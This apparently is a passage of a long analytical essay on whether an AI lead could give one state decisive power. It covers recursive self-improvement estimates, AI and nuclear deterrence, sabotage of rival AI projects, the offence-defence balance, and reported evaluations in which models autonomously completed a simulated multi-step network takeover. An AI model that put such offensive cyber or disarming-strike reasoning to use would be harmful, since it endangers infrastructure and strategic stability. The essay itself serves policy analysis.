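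This calculation also doesn't match its use in the model. It gives the leader a fixed gain each year, which would make the logarithmic gap grow linearly. In the model, a positive λx makes the gap grow in proportion to its size, which is much faster in the long run. In the fastest runs, the gap therefore grows faster than the research behind the estimate supports.

The ranges for β and ρ are even less certain. Sytsma lets both vary from 0 to 1 and says that no historical data exist for either. At a typical value of 0.5 for each, their product is 0.25, more than twice the largest value of λxλz that the ranges allow when λx and λz are both negative. With plentiful hardware, most runs would therefore diverge even without self-reinforcing AI, so leads fade mainly because hardware is limited.

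### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, at between 1 and 16 times human productivity. The upper figure comes from a machine that works about four times as many hours as a person and is four times as efficient. Under this assumption, a country can keep adding AI workers without running short of people. But a hospital with ten times as many AI diagnosticians and the same number of nurses would not treat ten times as many patients.

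In an appendix, Sytsma considers the case where human labour remains necessary. Then, while AI still does little of the work, deploying more of it adds less to output, which weakens any feedback that depends on that added output. A decisive economic advantage remains possible, and Sytsma finds no general rule for whether the gap grows or shrinks.

The link from deployment to income looks weak so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Gains of that size could not produce a hundredfold gap, although the model concerns AI far more capable than those firms were using.

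The model also has only two sides, with no alliances and no explicit trade in AI services. A real follower might pool its chips with other countries or rent AI from the leader. Sytsma assumes that AI remains under its operators' control, which rules out a leader losing ground because its own systems fail. The model measures income rather than military power, and a much poorer state may still have nuclear weapons.

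### How far behind the followers are

The technology gap is the easiest of the three to compare with recent evidence. Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag stayed between four and fourteen months.

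According to Business Today (2026), Stanford HAI's 2026 index, by contrast, concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had exchanged the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%. The two sources differ on whether a Chinese model has ever taken the lead, presumably because they use different tests. Their estimates of the gap are fairly close, though, since a model can be seven months behind and score only a few percent lower.

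The American lead in Stanford's figures was about 2% at the end of the decline that Abiri cites, and 2.7% in the 2026 edition. So the lead shrank quickly and then stopped shrinking. If the earlier decline had continued, China would be well ahead by now.

Open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run, limit how far other countries can fall behind. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months.

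Part of the difference may come from how one measures a lag. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 compares three methods. Suppose one closed model scores 150 in January, another scores 158 in June, and an open model scores 152 in October. The open model's lag is nine months if matched to the January model and four if matched to the June model. A line drawn between the two closed models crosses 152 in February, which gives a lag of nearly eight months. scaling01 prefers fitting a smooth trend because firms release new models at irregular intervals.

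The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At 14 points a year, a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same seven-month lag would leave the follower about 16 points behind. A government that tracks only the lag in months might miss the kind of divergence the model describes.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows why the technology gap alone is not enough to judge a lead. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. Sytsma accepts this as evidence that followers can close the technology gap. But he argues that efficient models do not by themselves close the gap in deployment, and do nothing to close the gap in infrastructure, where the United States still has several times as much AI computing power as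 China. China has also shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale, so it could gain a lead without the best models.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Most of the extreme runs in the RAND model require AI progress to reinforce itself. AI companies have published several figures that suggest it might. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's count, its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Anthropic's coding agent.

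Cunningham and colleagues collected other figures that bear more directly on research. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In a comparison of research decisions in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less.

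All these numbers come from companies that benefit if investors believe progress is about to accelerate. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. When METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers more widely, the workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR experiment, in 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

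AI gets weaker results when it has to improve a well-developed method. The Decoder describes METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast with 82 improvements, and by METR's rough estimate, each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions.

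*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches fills many baskets at first, but its early pace is a poor predictor of how long it can continue. AI could similarly produce a burst of improvements and then stall, unless each new model can make harder improvements than the last.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

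Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback is. Acceleration is self-sustaining, in their terms, if AI progress speeds up without any additional researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They derive a condition with three factors:

r × e × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The second factor, e, is how much research effort rises with each additional ECI point. The 6.5 is how strongly the ECI responds to greater algorithmic efficiency, which is inferred from the ECI's relationship with computing power.

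They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is 1. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic would meet it if switching to a model one point better raised its research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which the researchers spread over the 16 points by which Claude's score had risen since February 2025. This gives about 9% a point, too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

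That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite is 10 times a year instead of 3. Using it in the same formula raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. If the true gain was only twofold, e would be about 4%, and the feedback would fall short of the threshold with either estimate of progress.

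The 9% is also an average over a period in which the feedback was probably strengthening, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The calculation leaves out the slower loop in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. In the RAND model, that loop is the main route to dominance when AI does not improve itself. In comments published by METR (2026) in July, two of the paper's authors called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

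Fast progress alone would not settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number, similar to the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of a further improvement, the effect dies out after a total of 10 improvements, counting the first. If each leads to 1.1, the effect never dies out, but after ten rounds it is only 2.6 times as strong as at the start. The two cases would look similar for several rounds, so AI can cross the threshold of 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. It can also improve quickly without crossing the threshold. Much of the recent progress could come from growth in the stock of AI computing power, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive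 growth*.

Computing power may also limit how much AI researchers can achieve. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American lab will soon grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, almost all of them AI. They would all have to share the lab's chips. If a lab has 50,000 chips and each experiment uses 1,000 of them for a day, it can run only 50 experiments a day, however many researchers it has. Better ideas would make each experiment more useful but wouldn't increase the number the lab could run. This shortage makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but it also makes a country's existing hardware advantage more valuable.

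An acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, than work with messier goals. Suppose training a model consists of two steps that cost 50 units each, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls from 100 to 55, and further savings on that step cannot bring the total below 50. Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

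### From faster research to a wider lead

Faster AI research widens a lead only if the leader benefits more than its followers. Below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, progress slows as AI gets better, unless someone adds researchers or chips. So if two rivals had the same inputs, the one ahead would improve more slowly, and its lead would shrink even without imitation. Above the threshold, the leader would improve faster, and λx would be positive unless imitation cancelled the difference. Their central estimate is below the threshold, which implies that λx is still negative. If so, most of the RAND model's extreme runs describe a possible future rather than the present.

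However, the United States has more computing power than China, which can keep American models ahead even if feedback alone would let the lead fade. That would be consistent with Chinese models staying four to fourteen months behind since 2023, although export controls and Chinese efficiency gains have also affected the lag.

These lags cover only models that developers have released or published results for. A company that uses its best model for its own research before selling it could be further ahead than the public figures suggest. Until the release, its rivals could neither use the model to speed up their own research nor imitate its outputs. If companies start keeping their best models private for longer, λx could rise even if the models are no better at research.

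## Could a lead in AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A state a hundred times richer than its rival might still be unable to invade it or overthrow its government. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output. The two allies have had little success in making North Korea do anything it strongly opposes, because it has nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons limit what a lead in AI can achieve in the same way, even a very large shift in relative power might bring only a modest strategic advantage.

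### Why nuclear weapons limit other advantages

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the threat of retaliation much of the credit. In a chapter for Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon stresses that a nuclear missile can destroy a city without first defeating the army that defends it. Before 1945, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces and economy relative to its enemies'. A state with a secure second strike can destroy an enemy's cities even after its own army has been defeated.

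Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war, and a disputed province is worth 100 to state A and 300 to state B. A would accept a risk of up to 10% to get the province (100/1,000), and B would accept up to 30%. B can outbid A regardless of either side's income or number of tanks.

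In the same example, if the province is worth only 50 to B, B will accept a risk of no more than 5%, and A prevails. Nuclear weapons therefore protect what a state values most, such as its core territory and the survival of its government, much better than they protect its trade terms or its claim to a distant reef. Most states have no nuclear weapons, so they have this protection only if a nuclear ally provides it.

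### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it got surprisingly little from its rival. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States did not use its bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building one, and the Soviets tested theirs in August 1949. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders held back because they did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and because they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

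On the opposing reading, the monopoly brought large gains that are hard to see because they are events it prevented. Winston Churchill said in 1949 that only the American bomb had kept the Soviet Union from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union also let supply aircraft reach Berlin, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what it wanted. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody knows whether Stalin wanted to invade, and a country that had just lost more than 20 million people had other reasons to avoid a war.

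The lead was also smaller than "monopoly" implies. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, probably too few to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union, whose army could have occupied much of Western Europe in response. The Soviet Union therefore had a conventional deterrent. The period is good evidence that sole possession of a terrible weapon does not make rivals obey, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a lead left rivals unable to retaliate.

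### How AI might remove the limit

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both take seriously the possibility that a lead in superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both works for the worry that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or provide impenetrable missile defence. A third way to overcome deterrence is to interfere with the command systems that carry launch orders.

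*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a first strike would pay. The strike succeeds with probability π and brings the attacker V. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D, and the attempt costs I either way. The strike breaks even when V equals

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

For example, if D = 1,000 and I = 10, an attacker with a 60% chance of success would need a prize worth about 683. At 90% the threshold falls to about 122, and at 99% to about 20.

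To have a high chance of destroying a whole arsenal, an attacker must be nearly certain of destroying each part of it. If the chances are independent, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 60% chance of destroying them all. To have a 90% chance of destroying all ten, it needs about a 99% chance against each. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

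*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it argues the loser could not credibly threaten a second strike because the winner would dominate in every domain. But that assumes AGI would let a state escape nuclear retaliation, which is the main point in dispute.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more concrete case, based on cost. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the missile's owner can stay ahead by building more missiles. AI that automates design, testing and paperwork might cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, while a rival without that AI still pays $1 million for each missile. The leading country could also afford many more satellites and underwater drones to look for submarines. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

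Judging by his figures for two American rocket companies, this would be difficult. Research and administration account for about half of one company's spending and 70% of the other's, so even eliminating those costs entirely would not cut either company's total tenfold. AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the remaining costs, which include materials and technicians' wages. In his example, the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, whereas a tenfold cut would leave it costing $1 million, the same as the missile.

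Pimpale points out that design and testing also account for much of the price of bought components, so some of the remaining costs would fall too. A rich enough leading state can also win even if interceptors cost more than missiles. If it can spend twenty times as much as its rival, it can afford to pay ten times as much for each interceptor as the rival pays for each missile.

### Countermeasures

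Fearon replies that a threatened state would respond and would have many ways to do so, even without advanced AI of its own. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, largely agree.

| Route | What AI might add | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | Software that combines data from many sensors and narrows the search | Decoys, jamming, netting over roads, more frequent movement |
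| Missile defence | Better tracking, cheaper interceptors | More missiles, decoys, missiles that change course, other means of delivery |
| Interference with command systems | Cyberattacks that delay or block launch orders | Networks with no outside connection, duplicate systems, orders prepared in advance |

Britain already prepares orders for its nuclear-armed submarines in advance. Each carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, so an attacker that stopped the government in London from giving orders would still have to find the submarines to rule out a nuclear response.

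Fearon also argues that nobody could test a disarming strike, because it would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working at the same time against an enemy trying to deceive them. Lalwani asks how a president would react to news that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The only full test would be to attack, and a mistake could mean losing several cities.

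Deterrence could still weaken without failing completely. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% could devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Suppose that, in the auction for the province, AI cuts A's expected loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 200. A would now accept a risk of up to 50% instead of 10%, and could outbid B's 30%. AI could therefore bring a strategic advantage well before it made a perfect first strike possible, provided that leaders agree with the supporters of damage limitation.

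### First-mover advantages in conventional war

In an essay for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that the advantages of having military AGI first are easy to overstate, even when nobody uses nuclear weapons. Armies try to be unpredictable. If a general chooses between two roads by tossing a coin, even a perfect planner on the other side will guess right only half the time. Germany defeated France in 1940 by hiding the direction of its main attack, but the Allies could have encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger thinks AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

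Machines that fight faster than people are also obvious targets, so they would be useful only as long as factories could replace them, like the drones in Ukraine. Weisiger's argument applies best to wars between strong, well-prepared forces, since he expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and the rest. But a modern army that defeats a weaker one may still not gain control of the country. The United States defeated the Afghan and Iraqi armies quickly but could not impose the governments it wanted.

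### Physics, speed and secrecy

Some of the disagreement about AI and nuclear weapons is about the physics of finding submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search mainly by sound, which the ocean distorts and covers with noise. Pimpale expects satellites to find submarines with lasers or by detecting the faint wakes they leave on the surface. Winter-Levy doubts that any network could track every submarine continuously. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that combining so much sensor data may be impossible for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he agrees with that stronger claim. Experiments at sea could narrow these disputes.

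Other disagreements are about speed. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI creates new threats faster than states can adapt their arsenals. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that formal construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. States can deploy netting and simple decoys much faster. An attacker would also need years to build missile defences, so the most sudden threat is software that extracts more information from data the attacker already collects.

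Slow adaptation has given a rival an opening before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Its tracking was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

Secrecy can help either side. A rival can see new satellites and interceptors, but it may not notice that American software has become better at reading satellite images, so it may not realise that it needs new countermeasures. But the attacker cannot be sure that it has identified every decoy, and it cannot test malicious code on a rival's real command network without risking discovery. A lead that depends on secrecy is also harder to use for coercion, because a state that wants concessions has to convince its rival that the rival's weapons are vulnerable, which tells the rival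 what to fix.

A disarming strike on Russia looks out of reach unless AI advances much faster than a frightened government can respond. Smaller arsenals are more exposed. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a missile defence system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

### The effects of belief

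Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, is an example from before the current AI boom. Fearon reports that Russia seems to have developed it partly because it worried about American missile defences, although they could not have stopped a large Russian attack.

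Fear could also make a crisis more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a state which thinks it could lose its weapons to a surprise attack has to take ambiguous warnings more seriously, because it may have nothing left to launch if it waits for confirmation. It might also give lower-ranking officers launch authority, which protects against the loss of its leaders but makes an accident more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that beliefs about technological progress also affect how much risk states will take in adding AI to their nuclear systems. All of this can happen even if the rival's AI poses no real threat to the state's weapons.

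### Why a declining state might attack first

War is expensive, so two states that expect power to shift should both prefer a bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why they may fail to reach one. Suppose A and B dispute territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A has a 70% chance of winning a war now but expects only a 30% chance next year. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory.

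If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, B can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year A could expect only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so B would have no reason to offer more than 20. Waiting is worth at most 120, so A attacks now.

Both would be better off if B gave A the whole 100 this year and 40 next year. A would get 140 instead of the 130 it can expect from war, and B would get 60 instead of 50. But next year B will be strong enough to hand over only 20, and A knows that nobody can make B keep its promise of 40. A therefore fights now to avoid the poor terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects B to attack.

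Whether A attacks depends on the size and speed of the shift. In this example, A would wait if it expected its chance of winning next year to be above 40%, because a large enough concession this year could make up for its decline. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several kinds of war to such large, rapid shifts. Ten years of relative decline would therefore be more dangerous if AI compressed it into one. A also acts on its own forecast, so an expected fall below 40% would lead it to attack even if its chance of winning would in fact have stayed at 70%.

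Suppose nuclear weapons raise the losses from war to 500 for each side. A can then expect 140 − 500 = −360 from fighting now, so it does better by waiting, even if it expects to lose all the territory next year. It would start such a war only to avoid something much worse than losing territory, such as its own destruction. A nuclear power that fears a rival's progress in AI therefore has good reason to look for a less destructive way to stop that progress.

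### Sabotage of AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to maintain stability, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to giving one state dominance. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and go as far as strikes on data centres. If every state expected its bid for dominance to fail, none would have much reason to try.

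The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival crosses a threshold that outsiders cannot easily observe. A state that acts early has little evidence, and the rival can claim it was only building commercial software. But if the state waits for more evidence, it may act too late because, as Pimpale warns, the rival will already have trained the AI it needs. Copies of a trained model can also survive the destruction of the data centre that produced it.

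Mueller doubts that a state could protect every input to its AI from sabotage. If stopping a rival is worth 100 times the resources an attempt takes, any chance of success above 1% makes the attempt worthwhile, unless the attacker fears retaliation. A state can't easily threaten retaliation if it may never learn who attacked, though an attack subtle enough to hide may also do little damage.

Even if a victim could identify its attacker, threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter the attack. Suppose AI has raised A's power from 60 to 90 and B's from 40 to 50. If B destroys A's AI and A destroys B's in return, they go back to 60 and 40. B has lost 10 units, but the gap has shrunk from 40 to 20, and A's share of their combined power has fallen from 64% to 60%. Mueller compares B to a losing chess player who gladly gives up a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter B, A would have to threaten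 something worse, which would make a wider war more likely.

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also think a preventive war is less likely because policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That attitude may change, as they also quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. They think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

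China may not want to stop American AI development. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and make better use of it. A government with that plan would want American laboratories left intact so that it could steal from them.

Taiwan is a more likely cause of war. China and the United States were already at odds over its status before AI made Taiwan's chip factories valuable. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Such a war could start even if neither government had planned to attack the other's AI.

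## Can AI be designed or released so that it favours defence?

Governments would have less reason to sabotage a rival's AI, or to fight over the factories that supply it, if that AI could protect its owner but not help its owner attack anyone. To move AI in that direction, researchers and companies have proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, limiting what models will do, or choosing who gets them first. All of these proposals assume that some states will lead in AI, and are meant to limit what those states can do with the lead.

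### Jervis's two variables

Even when no state wants to expand, states may feel threatened by each other because arms that make one state safer often make its neighbours less safe. This is called the security dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that two variables largely determine how severe it is.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends partly on cost. Suppose a state can offset each unit of a rival's arms with half a unit of its own. If A adds 10 units, B responds with 5, A responds with 2.5, and the race dies down after the two sides have added about 20 units in total. If it takes one and a half units to offset one, the additions are 10, 15, 22.5 and keep growing.

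The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Russia built its railways to a different gauge from its western neighbours. This slowed an invader's trains but did not help Russia invade anyone, so a neighbour that saw the tracks had no cause for alarm.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell the two apart | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The security dilemma remains, but states can usually manage it |
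| States can tell the two apart | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Most weapons are harder than railway tracks to classify as offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected new German forts on the French border to lead Central European countries to change their policies, because they would see that France could no longer march into Germany.

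On Jervis's account, AI would be safest if it made defence easier by more than it made attack easier, and if rivals could see that its owner was unable to attack with it. The second condition is hard for software to meet. A satellite can photograph a fort, but nobody outside a data centre can see whether the model inside is repairing its owner's code or looking for a way to break into someone else's.

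Costs are hard to compare too. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann answered critics who said scholars had no agreed definition of the balance and could not measure it. They compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For a computer network, the equivalent would be to compare what an attacker must spend to break in with what the owner has spent on defence.

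### Proposals for favouring defence

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that governments and researchers should speed up technologies that reduce dangers and slow down those that create them. He called this differential technological development. It may be enough for the protective technologies to arrive first, even if the dangerous ones are eventually developed. An engineered virus would do less harm in a world that already had good air filters and could make a vaccine within weeks.

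Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for a related approach he called defensive acceleration. He wanted faster work on vaccines, secure software and other protective technologies, and preferred those that people could use without relying on a central authority. A company that decides who may use its best security tool is pursuing his defensive aim, but it makes users depend on a central authority.

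AI companies can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them, or they can give defenders a new model before anyone else has it.

The value of giving defenders early access to a model depends on how fast they can fix flaws. Suppose a software company has 600 serious flaws in its code and can fix 50 a month. If attackers get an equally good model ten months later, 100 flaws will still be open, compared with 400 if they get it after four months. More chips would not help this company much, because it is short of people to write and test the repairs.

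### Why the balance changes with scale

AI gives attackers and defenders more of the same ability, so it matters what happens when both grow together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that such growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can walk around it. If the country and the invader both double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader can no longer get around it.

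Their model of software works in much the same way. A program contains N flaws, and an attacker and a defender both look for them. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. If the attacker's effort is enough to find A flaws and the defender's is enough to find D, the attacker can expect to have

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

usable flaws. The first term is the number the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 10 flaws, this gives:

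| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With equal effort, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. Below that point, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker flaws the defender has missed. Above it, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. The bottom row matters most for relative power because the defender has found every flaw, so the attacker gains nothing from twice the effort, or even a hundred times.

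Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If both sides use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table shows. If programmers keep adding flaws, the defender has to find them faster than they appear.

Some kinds of conflict don't reach the point where growing investment by both sides favours defence. In a simple model of missile defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 80%, an average of 2 missiles get through when 10 interceptors face 10 missiles, and 20 get through when 100 face 100. To escape this pattern, the defender would have to fill the air with so many interceptors that no path remained open, but the interceptors would then start to collide with or destroy one another. Defensive drones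 might be able to fill the air this way because they can hover and coordinate, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

AI that makes everything more plentiful might therefore end up favouring the defender in software but the attacker in missile warfare. Even in software, a state that invests in defence may first have to survive a period in which growth helps the attacker.

### Cyber capability in 2026

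Finding software flaws was a largely theoretical use of AI when Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, but by 2026 it was one of the most closely measured. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The newer estimate implies nearly sixfold growth a year, up from about 2.8-fold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

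Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model improved most on simulated attacks that take many steps. The model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises and completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version tested in May completed the takeover in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed AISI's other simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

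The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the tests measure how much better attackers have become against a passive target. A real company could use the same model to spot the intruder, so the results don't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

### Who received Mythos and Astra

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, which it said would give defenders a head start. The eleven launch partners besides Anthropic are all based in the United States and include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which it did not name. Many of the new members run power, water, health or communications systems, or maintain software that other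 organisations depend on.

Anthropic later offered its Mythos models in two forms, Mythos 5 for vetted organisations and Fable 5, which blocked or limited risky requests, for the public. Ten days after the June expansion, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

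Late in June, the US government let American organisations that run critical infrastructure, reportedly around 100 of them, use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. For a few days, a tool meant to protect the world's software was available only to users in one country. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

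OpenAI also divided access to its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to its September announcement, a limited set of organisations got access on the 3rd, before paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was already close, since AISI had found in May that GPT-5.5 performed above the earlier trend. However, the newer Mythos did better in AISI's tests.

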